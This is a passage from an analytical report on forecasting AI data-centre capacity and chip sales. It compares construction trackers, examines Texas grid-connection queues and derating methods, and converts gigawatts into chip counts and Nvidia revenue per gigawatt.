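The exception matters because a roof can go up much faster than the equipment is installed, so a forecast based only on the roof can put the opening too early. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, planned one for the cloud company Nebius, with 100 MW due by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the shell went up very fast, but in mid-December only about 25 MW was running and workers were still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW.

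SynMax estimates completion dates from the history of other projects instead of a fixed allowance. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* describes weekly satellite checks of 886 campuses for three milestones: land clearing, the first structure and the end of construction. The company calculates an earliest, a median and a latest date for each project from the fastest, average and slowest completion times on record, then recalculates the range when the first structure appears.

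Suppose that past projects took between 8 and 30 months from first structure to completion, with a median of 14 (invented numbers). If the first steel appears at a site in January 2027, the forecast completion date is March 2028, with a range from September 2027 to July 2029. The forecaster can dismiss a developer's promise to open in June 2027, because the project would have to be faster than any on record. A new building method, such as Meta's tents, could still break the record.

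The median assumes that a project moves at an ordinary pace. SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live* describes a newer forecast that adjusts a project's online date each week, within its range, based on visible progress. The forecast covered about 8 GW of projects at launch, and SynMax was due to add about 22 GW more within weeks.

SynMax forecasts when construction will end, which may not be when a data centre gets power. It argues that the two usually happen close together, and it now sends drones with thermal cameras to check. But a finished building can still wait for a grid connection, so the forecaster also needs evidence about the power supply.

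### Adding up the sites

A forecaster has to split each campus into the parts that will open at different times before adding up capacity. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but promised only 50 MW of it for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that some public estimates nevertheless included the full 1.2 GW for that year.

Next, the forecaster estimates the chance that each part will open by the target date. This is the chance that the owner will ever finish the part, multiplied by the chance that a part that does get finished will open in time. Multiplying the result by the part's IT power gives its expected capacity, and the forecast is the sum of the expected capacities of all the parts.

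As an example with invented numbers, suppose it is mid-2027 and a forecaster wants to know how much capacity will have opened at three sites by the end of 2028.

| Site | IT power | Evidence | Chance the owner finishes it | Chance it opens in time, if so | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 MW | Roof on, chillers still to come | 100% | 95% | 190 MW |
| B | 400 MW | Land cleared; median date is December 2028 | 100% | 50% | 200 MW |
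| C | 1,000 MW | Land bought but not cleared; first-time developer | 40% | 25% | 100 MW |
| Total | 1,600 MW | | | | 490 MW |

The three owners have announced 1,600 MW in total, and the forecast is 490 MW, although no combination of the sites adds up to 490 MW. If the sites are independent, the two most likely results are 200 MW (A alone) and 600 MW (A and B), at 43% each, and there is a 10% chance that site C opens and takes the total to 1,000 MW or more. The expected total is a good guide when the list has hundreds of sites of similar size, but a poorer one when a few giant campuses dominate, which is why the Federal Reserve simulations described earlier clustered around two values. Real projects aren't fully independent, since a shortage of transformers would delay many sites at once.

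The numbers for site C are the most doubtful in the table, and they strongly affect the total. If C's developer had a good record, the forecaster might raise the two chances to 60% and 50%. That would raise C's expected capacity to 300 MW and the total by 41%, to 690 MW, even though nothing at the sites had changed.

According to BloombergNEF, the 52 giant projects by first-time builders total 87 GW. It also found that developers are attempting bigger jumps in size than they used to. The median ratio of a large project's size to that of its developer's biggest finished project rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025. Sightline Climate found that actual delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

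This is a good reason to give first-time developers lower odds, though it doesn't show how much lower. BloombergNEF says inexperience makes projects harder to carry out but may not lead to cancellations. A forecaster who agrees would mainly lower the estimated chance that a project opens in time, and would lower it less once construction begins, because the risks have historically narrowed at that point.

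Trackers handle doubtful projects in different ways. According to SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is*, the company adjusts its forecast for typical delays and for how often each type of owner cancels. It assumes that projects more than about three years away will slip at a similar rate to nearer ones. These adjustments can be large. In SynMax's April report, nearly 600 projects totalling more than 30 GW had claimed a 2026 opening, but the company thought only 10 GW, from about 200 projects, was likely to open that year.

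SemiAnalysis relies more on a cutoff. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard a project as past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. They assign speculative projects to 2028 or later, or leave them out. In the example, a cutoff like this would drop site C and lower the forecast to 390 MW. Omitting one such site makes little difference, but a hundred sites like C would have an expected capacity of 10 GW, all of which the forecast would miss.

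### The main trackers compared

The best-known sources define what they count in different ways, as the table shows. CBRE and JLL survey the property market, and the others follow individual projects.

| Tracker | What it counts | Minimum size | Region | Method | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI data centres, in IT and facility power | None stated; largest sites first | Mostly US, expanding | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Free |
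| SemiAnalysis | Over 5,000 data centres, in IT power | None stated | World | Permits, property and power records, satellite images | Sold |
| BloombergNEF | Data centres of all kinds, in IT power | None stated; sites under construction average 28 MW | World | Project database | Sold; summaries free |
| Sightline Climate | Projects announced since January 2024 | 50 MW | World | Announcements, permits, construction and grid data | Sold; summaries free |
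| SynMax | 886 campuses, in facility power | None stated | Mostly US, expanding | Weekly satellite images, thermal drones | Sold; some posts free |
| CBRE | Mainly space for rent | None stated | Eight North American markets | Market survey | Free report |
| JLL | Rented and hyperscaler-owned space | None stated | North America | Market survey | Free report |

SemiAnalysis, BloombergNEF, Sightline Climate and SynMax all sell their data, so outsiders can't check their figures for most sites. They also have a commercial reason to stress the errors in free alternatives. JLL and CBRE give their reports away but earn money from data-centre leasing and sales, so they benefit when clients believe space is scarce. Epoch AI's main weakness is its limited coverage.

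Forecasters of chip sales also need to check whether the capacity figures already depend on chip sales. SemiAnalysis compares its sites with estimates of how many chips each operator has received. This is a sensible check on capacity, but if analysts adjust the megawatts to match chip shipments, the megawatts are no longer independent evidence about those shipments. Epoch AI has a similar problem, because it uses estimates of who owns which chips to infer what is inside a building, and some of those estimates come from its own data-centre research. It says it uses only the ownership data that is independent of that research.

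### Why the published totals disagree

In late 2025 and early 2026, published figures for capacity "under construction" ranged from about 5 GW to 47 GW. The lowest, from Sightline Climate (2026), covers only projects that were under construction and due to open in 2026. Sightline's database had at least 16 GW due that year and 190 GW in total. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that Sightline misses many projects, and say that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves.

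The highest figure for capacity under construction, more than 47 GW worldwide, comes from *The data center boom* (2025) by MSCI, which supplies data to investors. About two months earlier, at the end of September 2025, BloombergNEF counted 23.1 GW worldwide at 831 sites. *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* (2026), by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, gives nearly 31.7 GW for 2025.

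Some of this gap may come from whether each firm counts IT power or facility power. BloombergNEF counts IT power, and its 23.1 GW is equivalent to 28 to 32 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. If Cushman & Wakefield counts facility power, the two firms roughly agree. Even then, MSCI's figure is about 50% higher than either. The reason is unclear, but MSCI may include whole campuses where work has begun on only a few buildings.

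Construction trackers can also understate the most recent quarter because some new sites are reported late. BloombergNEF found that 16% less capacity entered construction in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, but suspected that it hadn't yet heard about some of the new sites.

A single firm's figures can change even more when it changes what it counts. Building Design + Construction's *Data center market continues record growth* (2025) reported that JLL counted 8 GW of colocation capacity under construction in North America in mid-2025. Six months later, Batson's *North America Data Center Report* (2026) gave JLL's total as 35 GW. The two totals are not comparable, because JLL had added more than 40 markets and the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves, which made up about 40% of the new total. JLL revised its older figures to match the new definition, so the revised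 series is the one to use.

| Source | Date | Region | What "under construction" covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Early 2026 | World | Sites over 50 MW due to open in 2026 | 5 GW |
| CBRE | Mid-2026 | Eight North American markets | Mainly space for rent | 7.5 GW |
| JLL, old definition | Mid-2025 | North America | Colocation only | 8 GW |
| BloombergNEF | September 2025 | World | IT power at 831 sites | 23.1 GW |
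| Cushman & Wakefield | 2025 | World | Not specified | 31.7 GW |
| JLL, new definition | End of 2025 | North America | Rented and hyperscaler-owned | 35 GW |
| MSCI | December 2025 | World | Not specified | Over 47 GW |
| JLL, new definition | Mid-2026 | North America | Rented and hyperscaler-owned | 66 GW |

JLL's latest total is already well above the top of the old range, although it covers only one continent. The rise from 35 to 66 GW in six months seems to be mostly real growth, since both figures include hyperscaler-owned sites.

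Trackers disagree even about data centres that have already opened. Sightline Climate found that nearly 6 GW came online worldwide in 2025, according to Axios. ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies counted 8.9 GW. Sightline leaves out sites of 50 MW or less and anything announced before 2024, which probably explains much of the difference.

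The counts for smaller regions are higher still. Batson gives 9 GW of completions for North America alone, and SynMax gives about 11 GW for the United States. SynMax measures facility power, so at a PUE of 1.2 its figure is about 9.2 GW of IT power. That would match JLL's figure if JLL counts IT power. Jefferies' world total is slightly below both, so it must leave out some of what they include.

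These differences can easily distort a revenue forecast. Suppose a forecaster estimates chip revenue per gigawatt by dividing 2025 chip revenue by the capacity that opened that year. Using 8.9 GW instead of 6 GW lowers the estimate by about a third. Either figure could still produce a reasonable forecast if the forecast of new capacity comes from the same tracker and uses the same definition. Combining Sightline's 2025 additions with SynMax's 2026 forecast would overstate chip revenue, even if both firms had counted correctly.

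## What do requests for grid connections show?

Developers usually request electricity before work on the land begins, because connecting to the grid can take longer than constructing the building. Utilities and grid operators keep lists of these requests, known as large-load queues. The lists might help chip forecasters look several years further ahead than construction tracking allows, but the totals are far too high to use directly. In August 2026 the Texas queue held about 474 GW of requests, according to Data Center Frontier, which is more than five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met.

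### How a data centre gets its power

Procedures for requesting a grid connection differ between states, but most follow roughly the same order. In Texas, local utilities own the power lines and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid. A load of 75 MW or more counts as large there.

1. Application: the developer asks the local utility for a connection, stating the site, the megawatts it wants and the date it wants them.
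2. Study: engineers model whether the new load would overload lines or destabilise the grid, and what upgrades it would need. ERCOT reviews the results.
3. Agreement: the customer signs a contract and puts up money for the equipment.
4. Construction of the connection: the utility builds or upgrades lines and substations.
5. Energising: ERCOT gives permission to switch on. Since February 2026 it has first checked every large load for its effect on grid stability, five to eight months before the site takes any power.
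6. Ramp-up: the site's consumption grows over months or years as its buildings open and the chips arrive.

The wait can be very long. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

The large-load queue is easy to confuse with the better-known queue of power plants waiting to connect, because the totals can be similar. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), presented to ERCOT's board in June, reports that the operator was tracking about 438 GW of requests from large consumers and about 452 GW from generators. Solar farms and batteries made up three-quarters of the generator queue. For the whole country, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage waiting at the end of 2025, and neither figure includes data centres. Growth in the generator queue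 means that more companies want to sell electricity, which is little help in predicting chip demand.

### Why the requests add up to too much

Texas's queue of large loads seeking grid connections grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Billo reported in April that the queue had reached about 410 GW by 26 March 2026, and that data centres made up 87.6% of it. It had grown by 178 GW in less than three months. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) traced the latest jump to a batch of requests from customers of one utility, Oncor.

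Nobody could connect this much load by the dates the applicants want. Henry's *Large Load Update* describes the queue in autumn 2025, when it had just passed 200 GW. The queue included 80 projects of more than 1 GW each, which together would use about as much power as the state's record peak demand. Most projects in the queue aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of data centres in one year.

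ERCOT does not believe the total either. Taking the requests at face value gives a forecast of 367,790 MW for peak demand in 2032, compared with a record of 85,508 MW, and ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT considers this forecast wrong. Another ERCOT projection for 2032, cited in *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), is 175,000 MW, less than half as much.

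Duplicate requests are one reason grid queues overstate demand for chips. Suppose a company wants a single 500 MW data centre and doesn't know which utility can supply it soonest. It can apply to four utilities, build where it gets the best offer and drop the other three requests. Until it drops them, the queues include 2,000 MW of requests, but the company only intends to buy chips for 500 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that hyperscalers routinely secure several locations and quietly abandon some.

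Applying is also cheap. The minimum study fee in Texas is now $100,000, while Epoch AI estimates that it costs $44 billion to build and equip a gigawatt of IT power.

Some applicants may never intend to run a data centre. Land is worth more with a grid connection, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies that sell or lease sites with power secured or on its way. They also give the example of APR Energy, which announced a 400 MW Texas campus in June 2025 while it was still looking for a data-centre developer, a customer and partners. The first phase was due in early 2026, but they have seen no news of the campus since the announcement.

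Applicants had another reason to file in early 2026, because ERCOT was preparing to replace its process and would stop using the old one on 10 July. ERCOT received 198 new requests in the first quarter. Some of that surge probably reflects the deadline more than new plans to buy computers.

### Senate Bill 6 and what followed

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to discourage weak applications. A large customer now has to prove that it controls the site, pay a study fee, disclose overlapping requests and accept terms under which the grid operator can cut its power when electricity is short. The utility AEP Texas also asks customers to prove that they can pay and to provide construction money up front.

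Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings started to slow once Texas had this filter. ERCOT's totals don't clearly show a slowdown, since they more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026. The queue shrank slightly in February and early March 2026 after some cancellations, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). But ERCOT had another 137 requests waiting to be added, for about 140 GW by 2036, or roughly 1 GW each. The law may have made it harder for weak projects to advance but not stopped developers from applying.

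Ohio is a clearer example of a queue that shrank. In 2025 the state's regulators approved new terms for AEP Ohio that require a large data centre to pay for at least 85% of the electricity it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio then reported that data-centre requests had fallen from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. The drop did not mean that demand for chips had collapsed, since the rules had changed and the developers who left had probably ordered very few. The difference between the two states suggests that a commitment to pay for years of electricity deters speculation far better than a one-off fee.

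In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies qualifying projects together instead of one at a time. ERCOT places each request in one of three classes. "Base Load" (which here has nothing to do with steady, round-the-clock demand) consists mainly of projects that completed their studies under the old process. For "Studied Load" projects, the joint study will determine how much power they get and when. The third class is everything else, which ERCOT excludes from the batch.

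Governor Greg Abbott then slowed the process on 3 August by pausing new data-centre connections and ordering regulators to verify the projects, including who owned them and how much power and water they would need. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported BloombergNEF's warning that the audit could also cost projects up to $15 billion. ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for classifying the requests and instead issued conditional classifications on 3 September. Developers had three business days to dispute them, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). ERCOT aims to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). It expects to publish the batch's final transmission plan in autumn 2027.

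Companies now quote their Batch Zero megawatts to investors, but these totals are difficult to compare. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, expected about 14 GW of its requests to be eligible, according to Walton's *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (2026). The Energy Mag's *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) noted that the developer Cipher announced 3.2 GW of conditional classifications without disclosing the split between Base Load and Studied Load. If two developers each announce 3 GW, one might have completed its studies while the other is still waiting for an allocation.

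### How far the requests have got

The most detailed public breakdown of the Texas queue by stage dates from April 2026.

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Energised | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

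Nearly three-quarters of the queue was still at the application stage. That category also includes megawatts that ERCOT studied but did not approve, which return there until someone finds a way to connect them. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that 311 GW of the Texas queue was "phantom" demand. This is so close to ERCOT's 321 GW that the two may be largely the same count, in which case the estimate isn't independent evidence.

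A signed contract with a utility is a stronger sign, but it does not guarantee power either. AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 in its first-quarter results. By April, only 31 GW in ERCOT's entire queue had met the study requirements, including load already energised. Much of AEP's contracted load must therefore still have been waiting for the grid operator's approval, and AEP warns that timing depends on available resources.

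Even approved sites draw much less power than ERCOT has cleared them to use. In its March update, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to energise, and the highest monthly consumption of each site added up to 3,883 MW, or 43%. The slides date the consumption figure to March 2025. This may be a misprint, but if it is correct, the figure is a year older than the approvals and the percentage is too low. The April breakdown avoids this problem by using each site's all-time peak, which puts use at 5.9 GW of the 9.1 GW approved, or 65%.

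The gap may exist because a site is still filling its buildings, because its chips are not all busy at once, or because the customer asked for more power than it needed. A forecaster of electricity demand can treat these cases alike, but they have different consequences for chip sales. In the first case more chips are still to come, in the second the owner has already bought them, and in the third nobody will buy chips to use the extra capacity.

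### Derating a request step by step

Derating means reducing a claimed capacity to allow for projects that fail, are delayed or use less power than they requested. Grid operators do this to avoid building power plants and lines for data centres that never open.

PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia, looks for a firm commitment, such as a signed supply or construction agreement, for loads due within three years. For loads three to eight years out, where few customers have signed anything, it also accepts less certain projects but discounts them. This is a sensible rule for chip forecasters too. A project that hopes to open in 18 months and has no agreement is almost certainly late, but it is normal for a project planned for 2032 not to have one yet.

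The California Energy Commission, which produces the state's electricity forecast, applies three adjustments to the requests that utilities pass on. It sets a confidence level according to how far an application has advanced. It multiplies the result by a utilisation factor, which is the share of the requested capacity that a data centre is likely to draw. It then spreads the load over a ramp schedule, because a campus doesn't reach full consumption on its opening day. As a formula:

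Expected load in a given year = requested MW × confidence level × utilisation factor × share of ramp completed

Suppose a developer asks for 1,000 MW from January 2028. The utility has finished its study, but the customer has not signed a supply agreement, so the forecaster gives the project a 50% chance. Texas experience suggests a utilisation factor of about 65%. The ramp takes four years, in equal steps. (The request, the 50% and the ramp are invented.)

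| Year | Requested | After confidence level (50%) | After utilisation factor (65%) | Share of ramp completed | Expected load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 325 MW | 25% | 81 MW |
| 2029 | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 325 MW | 50% | 163 MW |
| 2030 | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 325 MW | 75% | 244 MW |
| 2031 | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 325 MW | 100% | 325 MW |

The 1,000 MW request becomes an expected load of 81 MW in the first year and about a third of the requested amount at the end. If the customer signed the agreement and the forecaster raised the confidence level to 90%, the final expected load would be 585 MW.

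Applying the full utilisation factor to the same request would undercount chips, because owners pay for idle chips too. Without the factor, the expected facility power in 2031 is 500 MW, which leaves 357 MW for computers at a peak PUE of 1.4. With the factor, the computers get 232 MW. The right figure lies between the two, and depends on how much of the unused power is due to idle chips rather than to empty halls or padded requests. No public figure separates these causes.

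The confidence level is much less reliable than it looks, because there is hardly any data from which to estimate it. The 5.9 GW energised in Texas is 1.3% of the 445.8 GW requested, but this percentage is not a conversion rate. The energised sites mostly applied years ago, when the queue was small, and most of the current requests are too recent to have succeeded or failed. Measuring the conversion rate would require following every request filed in one year, such as 2022, to see how many megawatts opened and when.

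In early 2026, ERCOT considered applying a historical "realization rate", based on whether data centres and crypto miners had energised when expected. It decided instead to recommend counting the loads that qualify for Batch Zero. ERCOT then doesn't have to estimate a percentage, but it still has to assume that the qualifying projects will open.

Crosier and colleagues faced the same uncertainty in choosing a growth rate for their model of Texas electricity prices. They chose 6 GW a year of new data-centre demand, a compromise between ERCOT's adjusted figures and those the utilities had supplied. Over six years that would add 36 GW, less than a tenth of the queue but close to the 33 GW that ERCOT forecast in 2025 for new data centres and crypto mining by 2031.

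### Data centres that make their own power

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can build its own power supply, usually a gas plant. The site may then open without ever appearing in a large-load queue, or may join the queue only later, when the developer wants a grid connection for backup or expansion. Missing these sites makes a forecast based on queues too low, while speculative requests make it too high. The two errors are unlikely to cancel out, because they concern different projects in different places.

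Requests for grid connections could miss a lot of on-site generation. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of announced on-site gas capacity for US data centres. It could match only about 69 GW (56%) of this to a target start date, and describes 50 GW as speculative projects with no timeline. If the grid continues to connect no more than 10 GW of data centres a year, BloombergNEF calculates that developers will need to build 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet its main forecast of US capacity.

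An announcement of on-site power is no more reliable than a request to a utility. New gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, according to Crosier and colleagues, so a developer who has not yet ordered any is unlikely to be running them before the early 2030s. Fuel cells can be an alternative. At Oracle's New Mexico campus, the developers withdrew their applications for gas turbines in April 2026 and applied for Bloom Energy fuel cells instead, but the fuel cells need the same unbuilt pipeline as the turbines. Before counting on-site capacity, a forecaster should check for an air permit, an equipment order and a gas supply.

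Sites with both grid and on-site power create the opposite problem, because their capacity can be counted twice. A 1,000 MW campus might have 600 MW of gas turbines on site and a request for 1,000 MW from the grid. Adding the two gives 1,600 MW, although the computers will never need more than 1,000 MW. Billo reported in April that new generation built alongside large loads in Texas had risen markedly since late 2025, so this mistake is becoming easier to make. The safest approach is to start from the campus's planned capacity and use grid and gas records only to judge when it will have power.

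### Which stage helps to predict chip purchases

Raw requests are close to useless for predicting how many chips companies will buy in a given year. The Texas queue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2024 and August 2026, and nothing suggests that companies planned to buy seven times as many chips. Requests can help show where developers hope to build four or more years from now. They are also a good source of project names to look up in satellite images and permits.

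Grid connection requests are most useful for forecasting once the customer has signed a supply agreement that commits it to pay and the site's grid studies are complete. A customer who has promised years of payments has a strong reason to fill the building. Power usually arrives long enough after signing to give one to three years' warning, about as much as construction does, and sometimes more where the utility has to build new lines. Agreements also cover sites where construction hasn't started. But a utility's "contracted" capacity can include earlier agreements, and only about a fifth of Dominion's in late 2025 had reached the supply contract.

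Stability assessments are better for judging when chips will arrive. Billo's June update listed about 3.9 GW of large loads due to energise in Texas in the last quarter of 2026. Because it takes about half a year to buy GPUs, a customer that reaches this stage has probably ordered its first chips or is about to. The list should therefore help forecast chip deliveries over the next two or three quarters, but it comes too late to give much warning of orders. The 3.9 GW also has to be discounted, because it would have increased the energised total by two-thirds in a single quarter, ERCOT drew up the list before the governor's pause, and some of the customers are crypto miners, who don't buy AI chips.

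Energising a site comes too late to predict its first chips, as the first racks at Abilene showed, but it can help predict later ones. A campus with a 1,000 MW agreement that has never drawn more than 300 MW may have up to 700 MW still to equip. In Texas, ERCOT had approved 3.2 GW by April that it had not yet seen in use, which would leave room for at most about 2.3 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. The room for new AI chips is smaller, because that figure includes crypto mines, idle machines and power that customers requested but will never need.

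## How many chips, and how much revenue, does a gigawatt represent?

Suppose a forecaster adds up the construction sites and expects 10 GW of IT power to open next year. To forecast chip sales, they need to know how many chips a gigawatt can power and how much revenue those chips bring in. The chip count is fairly easy to calculate, because chip makers publish the power use of most of their products. The revenue is much less certain. Nvidia estimates its own at $18 billion, $25 billion or $40 billion per gigawatt, depending on the chip generation.

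### From megawatts to chips

An AI chip takes up more of a building's IT power than its own rating suggests. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and the data centre needs storage and network equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI allows for both in its formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the most power a chip can draw for a sustained period. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. IT overhead is the power of all the computing equipment divided by the power of the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the product of the two overheads is 1.74, and Epoch AI uses the same figure for other companies' chips.

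Nvidia's B300 is a good chip to try, because by early 2026 it made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia had recently sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia rates it at 1,400 W, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports. One gigawatt of IT power therefore has room for about 410,000 of them:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ (1,400 W × 1.74) ≈ 410,000

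This estimate is slightly too low because the 1.74 comes from racks of the older B200 chip, in which the rest of the server takes a larger share of the power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,944 W of server power per B300. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 2,216 W per chip, so a gigawatt supports about 451,000 chips, 10% more. If the gigawatt were facility power and the peak PUE were 1.4, it would support only about 322,000.

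Chips differ a lot in speed, so forecasters often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing capacity. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second on paper. Nvidia lists 720 quadrillion per second for a rack of 72 B300s, or 10 quadrillion per chip. That assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips calculations involving zeros and doesn't help with most AI work, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 5 quadrillion. An H100 does 1.979 quadrillion, so a B300 equals 2.53 H100e and a gigawatt of B300s equals about 1.14 million H100e.

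| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per GW of IT power | H100e per chip | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 688,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,148,000 | 0.66 | 0.75 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,090 W | 478,000 | 2.53 | 1.21 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,216 W | 451,000 | 2.53 | 1.14 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,500–3,480 W | 287,000–400,000 | 8.84 | 2.5–3.5 million |

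The B300 looks worse than the B200 here because its main improvement is in 4-bit calculations, which this measure ignores.

The figures for Rubin, the GPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, are rough because Nvidia's data sheet doesn't give the chip's power in the main 72-chip rack. Nvidia says on its product page that 100 MW can support 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 W each, but this assumes Nvidia's own data-centre design. The investment research firm Bernstein puts the rack's rated power at 220 kW, according to 卜's Chinese news article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That is 3,056 W per chip, or about 3,480 W with Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment. At 2,500 to 3,480 W per chip, a gigawatt of Rubin chips has two to three times the computing capacity of a gigawatt of B300s.

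The formula can be tested where the number of chips is known. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had about 200,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 250,000 of the Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) at its two Colossus sites by April 2026. At the wattages in the table, these chips need about 830 MW of IT power. SpaceX told investors in May that the sites provide about 1.0 GW of "compute power". If it meant facility power, the two figures agree at a peak PUE of 1.2. If it meant IT power, the formula's estimate is 17% too low.

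### How long chips wait before they run

Epoch AI assumes that servers take one quarter to assemble, ship and install after Nvidia delivers the chips, about as long as they took at Abilene's first building.

For a Microsoft data centre that opened in the second quarter of 2025, for example, Epoch AI assumes that the building holds B200s, based on the chips Microsoft owned a quarter earlier. A revenue forecaster should count a campus due to open between April and June 2028 towards chip sales between January and March of that year. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so a delay of a few weeks can move billions of dollars of revenue from one fiscal year to the next.

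The evidence for a lag of exactly one quarter is weak. The cloud company CoreWeave once said that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Many operators waited much longer in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly delayed GB200 installations for months after delivery. Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing each AI company uses therefore allow for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

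When sales are growing quickly, even a short lag between delivery and operation leaves many chips idle. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 829,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 but was running only 562,000, because so many had arrived in the final months of the year. Estimating Meta's operating capacity from its purchases would have overstated it by almost half.

### Cost and revenue per gigawatt

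Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, down from its 2025 estimate of $44 billion. Servers and networking equipment account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility connections for $12 billion. Per gigawatt of facility power, the total is typically about $30 billion. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for all chips and all dates because it finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. If that continued, a forecaster could convert gigawatts to spending without knowing which chips the owner will install.

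Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt had risen from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. "Opportunity" presumably means what Nvidia could earn if a customer bought everything it offers, so actual revenue could be lower.

These figures also cover a growing list of products. Huang said the Hopper figure covered the chips and one type of networking, InfiniBand. The Vera Rubin figure adds Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, several more types of networking and a separate chip, designed by Groq, that produces AI output with very little delay.

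The table compares these figures with other estimates of what a gigawatt costs.

| Source | Gigawatt of | Total cost | Computing equipment | Building, land and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, any chip | IT power | $38 billion | $26 billion | $12 billion |
| Huang, March 2026 | Not stated | $50–60 billion | $35–43 billion | $15–17 billion |
| Huang, August 2026 | Not stated | $60 billion | $40 billion to Nvidia alone | Not stated |
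| Bernstein, Blackwell | Facility power | $40.5 billion | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin | Facility power | $47.3 billion | $32.3 billion | $15 billion |

Huang gave the March figures in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026).

Nvidia doesn't say whether it means IT power or facility power, but IT power seems more likely. Bernstein assumes that the racks use 78% of a site's power, so dividing its Vera Rubin figures by 0.78 converts them to IT power (ignoring the small amount of IT equipment outside the racks). This gives a total of $61 billion per gigawatt and $41 billion for the racks, almost the same as Huang's $60 billion and Nvidia's $40 billion. If Nvidia meant facility power, it would be claiming more revenue from a gigawatt than Bernstein thinks the complete racks would cost.

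For Blackwell, Nvidia's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt is just below the $26 billion that Epoch AI estimates for all computing equipment.

Nvidia's and Epoch AI's Hopper figures can also be reconciled. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated that Microsoft spent about $39,000 on AI servers for each H100e it added in 2024. At 688,000 H100s per gigawatt, that comes to $27 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure. Nvidia's $18 billion would then be about two-thirds of the total, with the rest going to server makers and other suppliers.

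The two sources conflict on Vera Rubin. Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt is 54% higher than Epoch AI's estimate for all computing equipment from every supplier. One reason is that Nvidia now sells more of the equipment in a data centre. Subtracting $15–17 billion for land, power and shell from Huang's total of $60 billion leaves about $44 billion for equipment. Nvidia would receive about nine-tenths of that. Its revenue per gigawatt can therefore rise much faster than its customers' costs.

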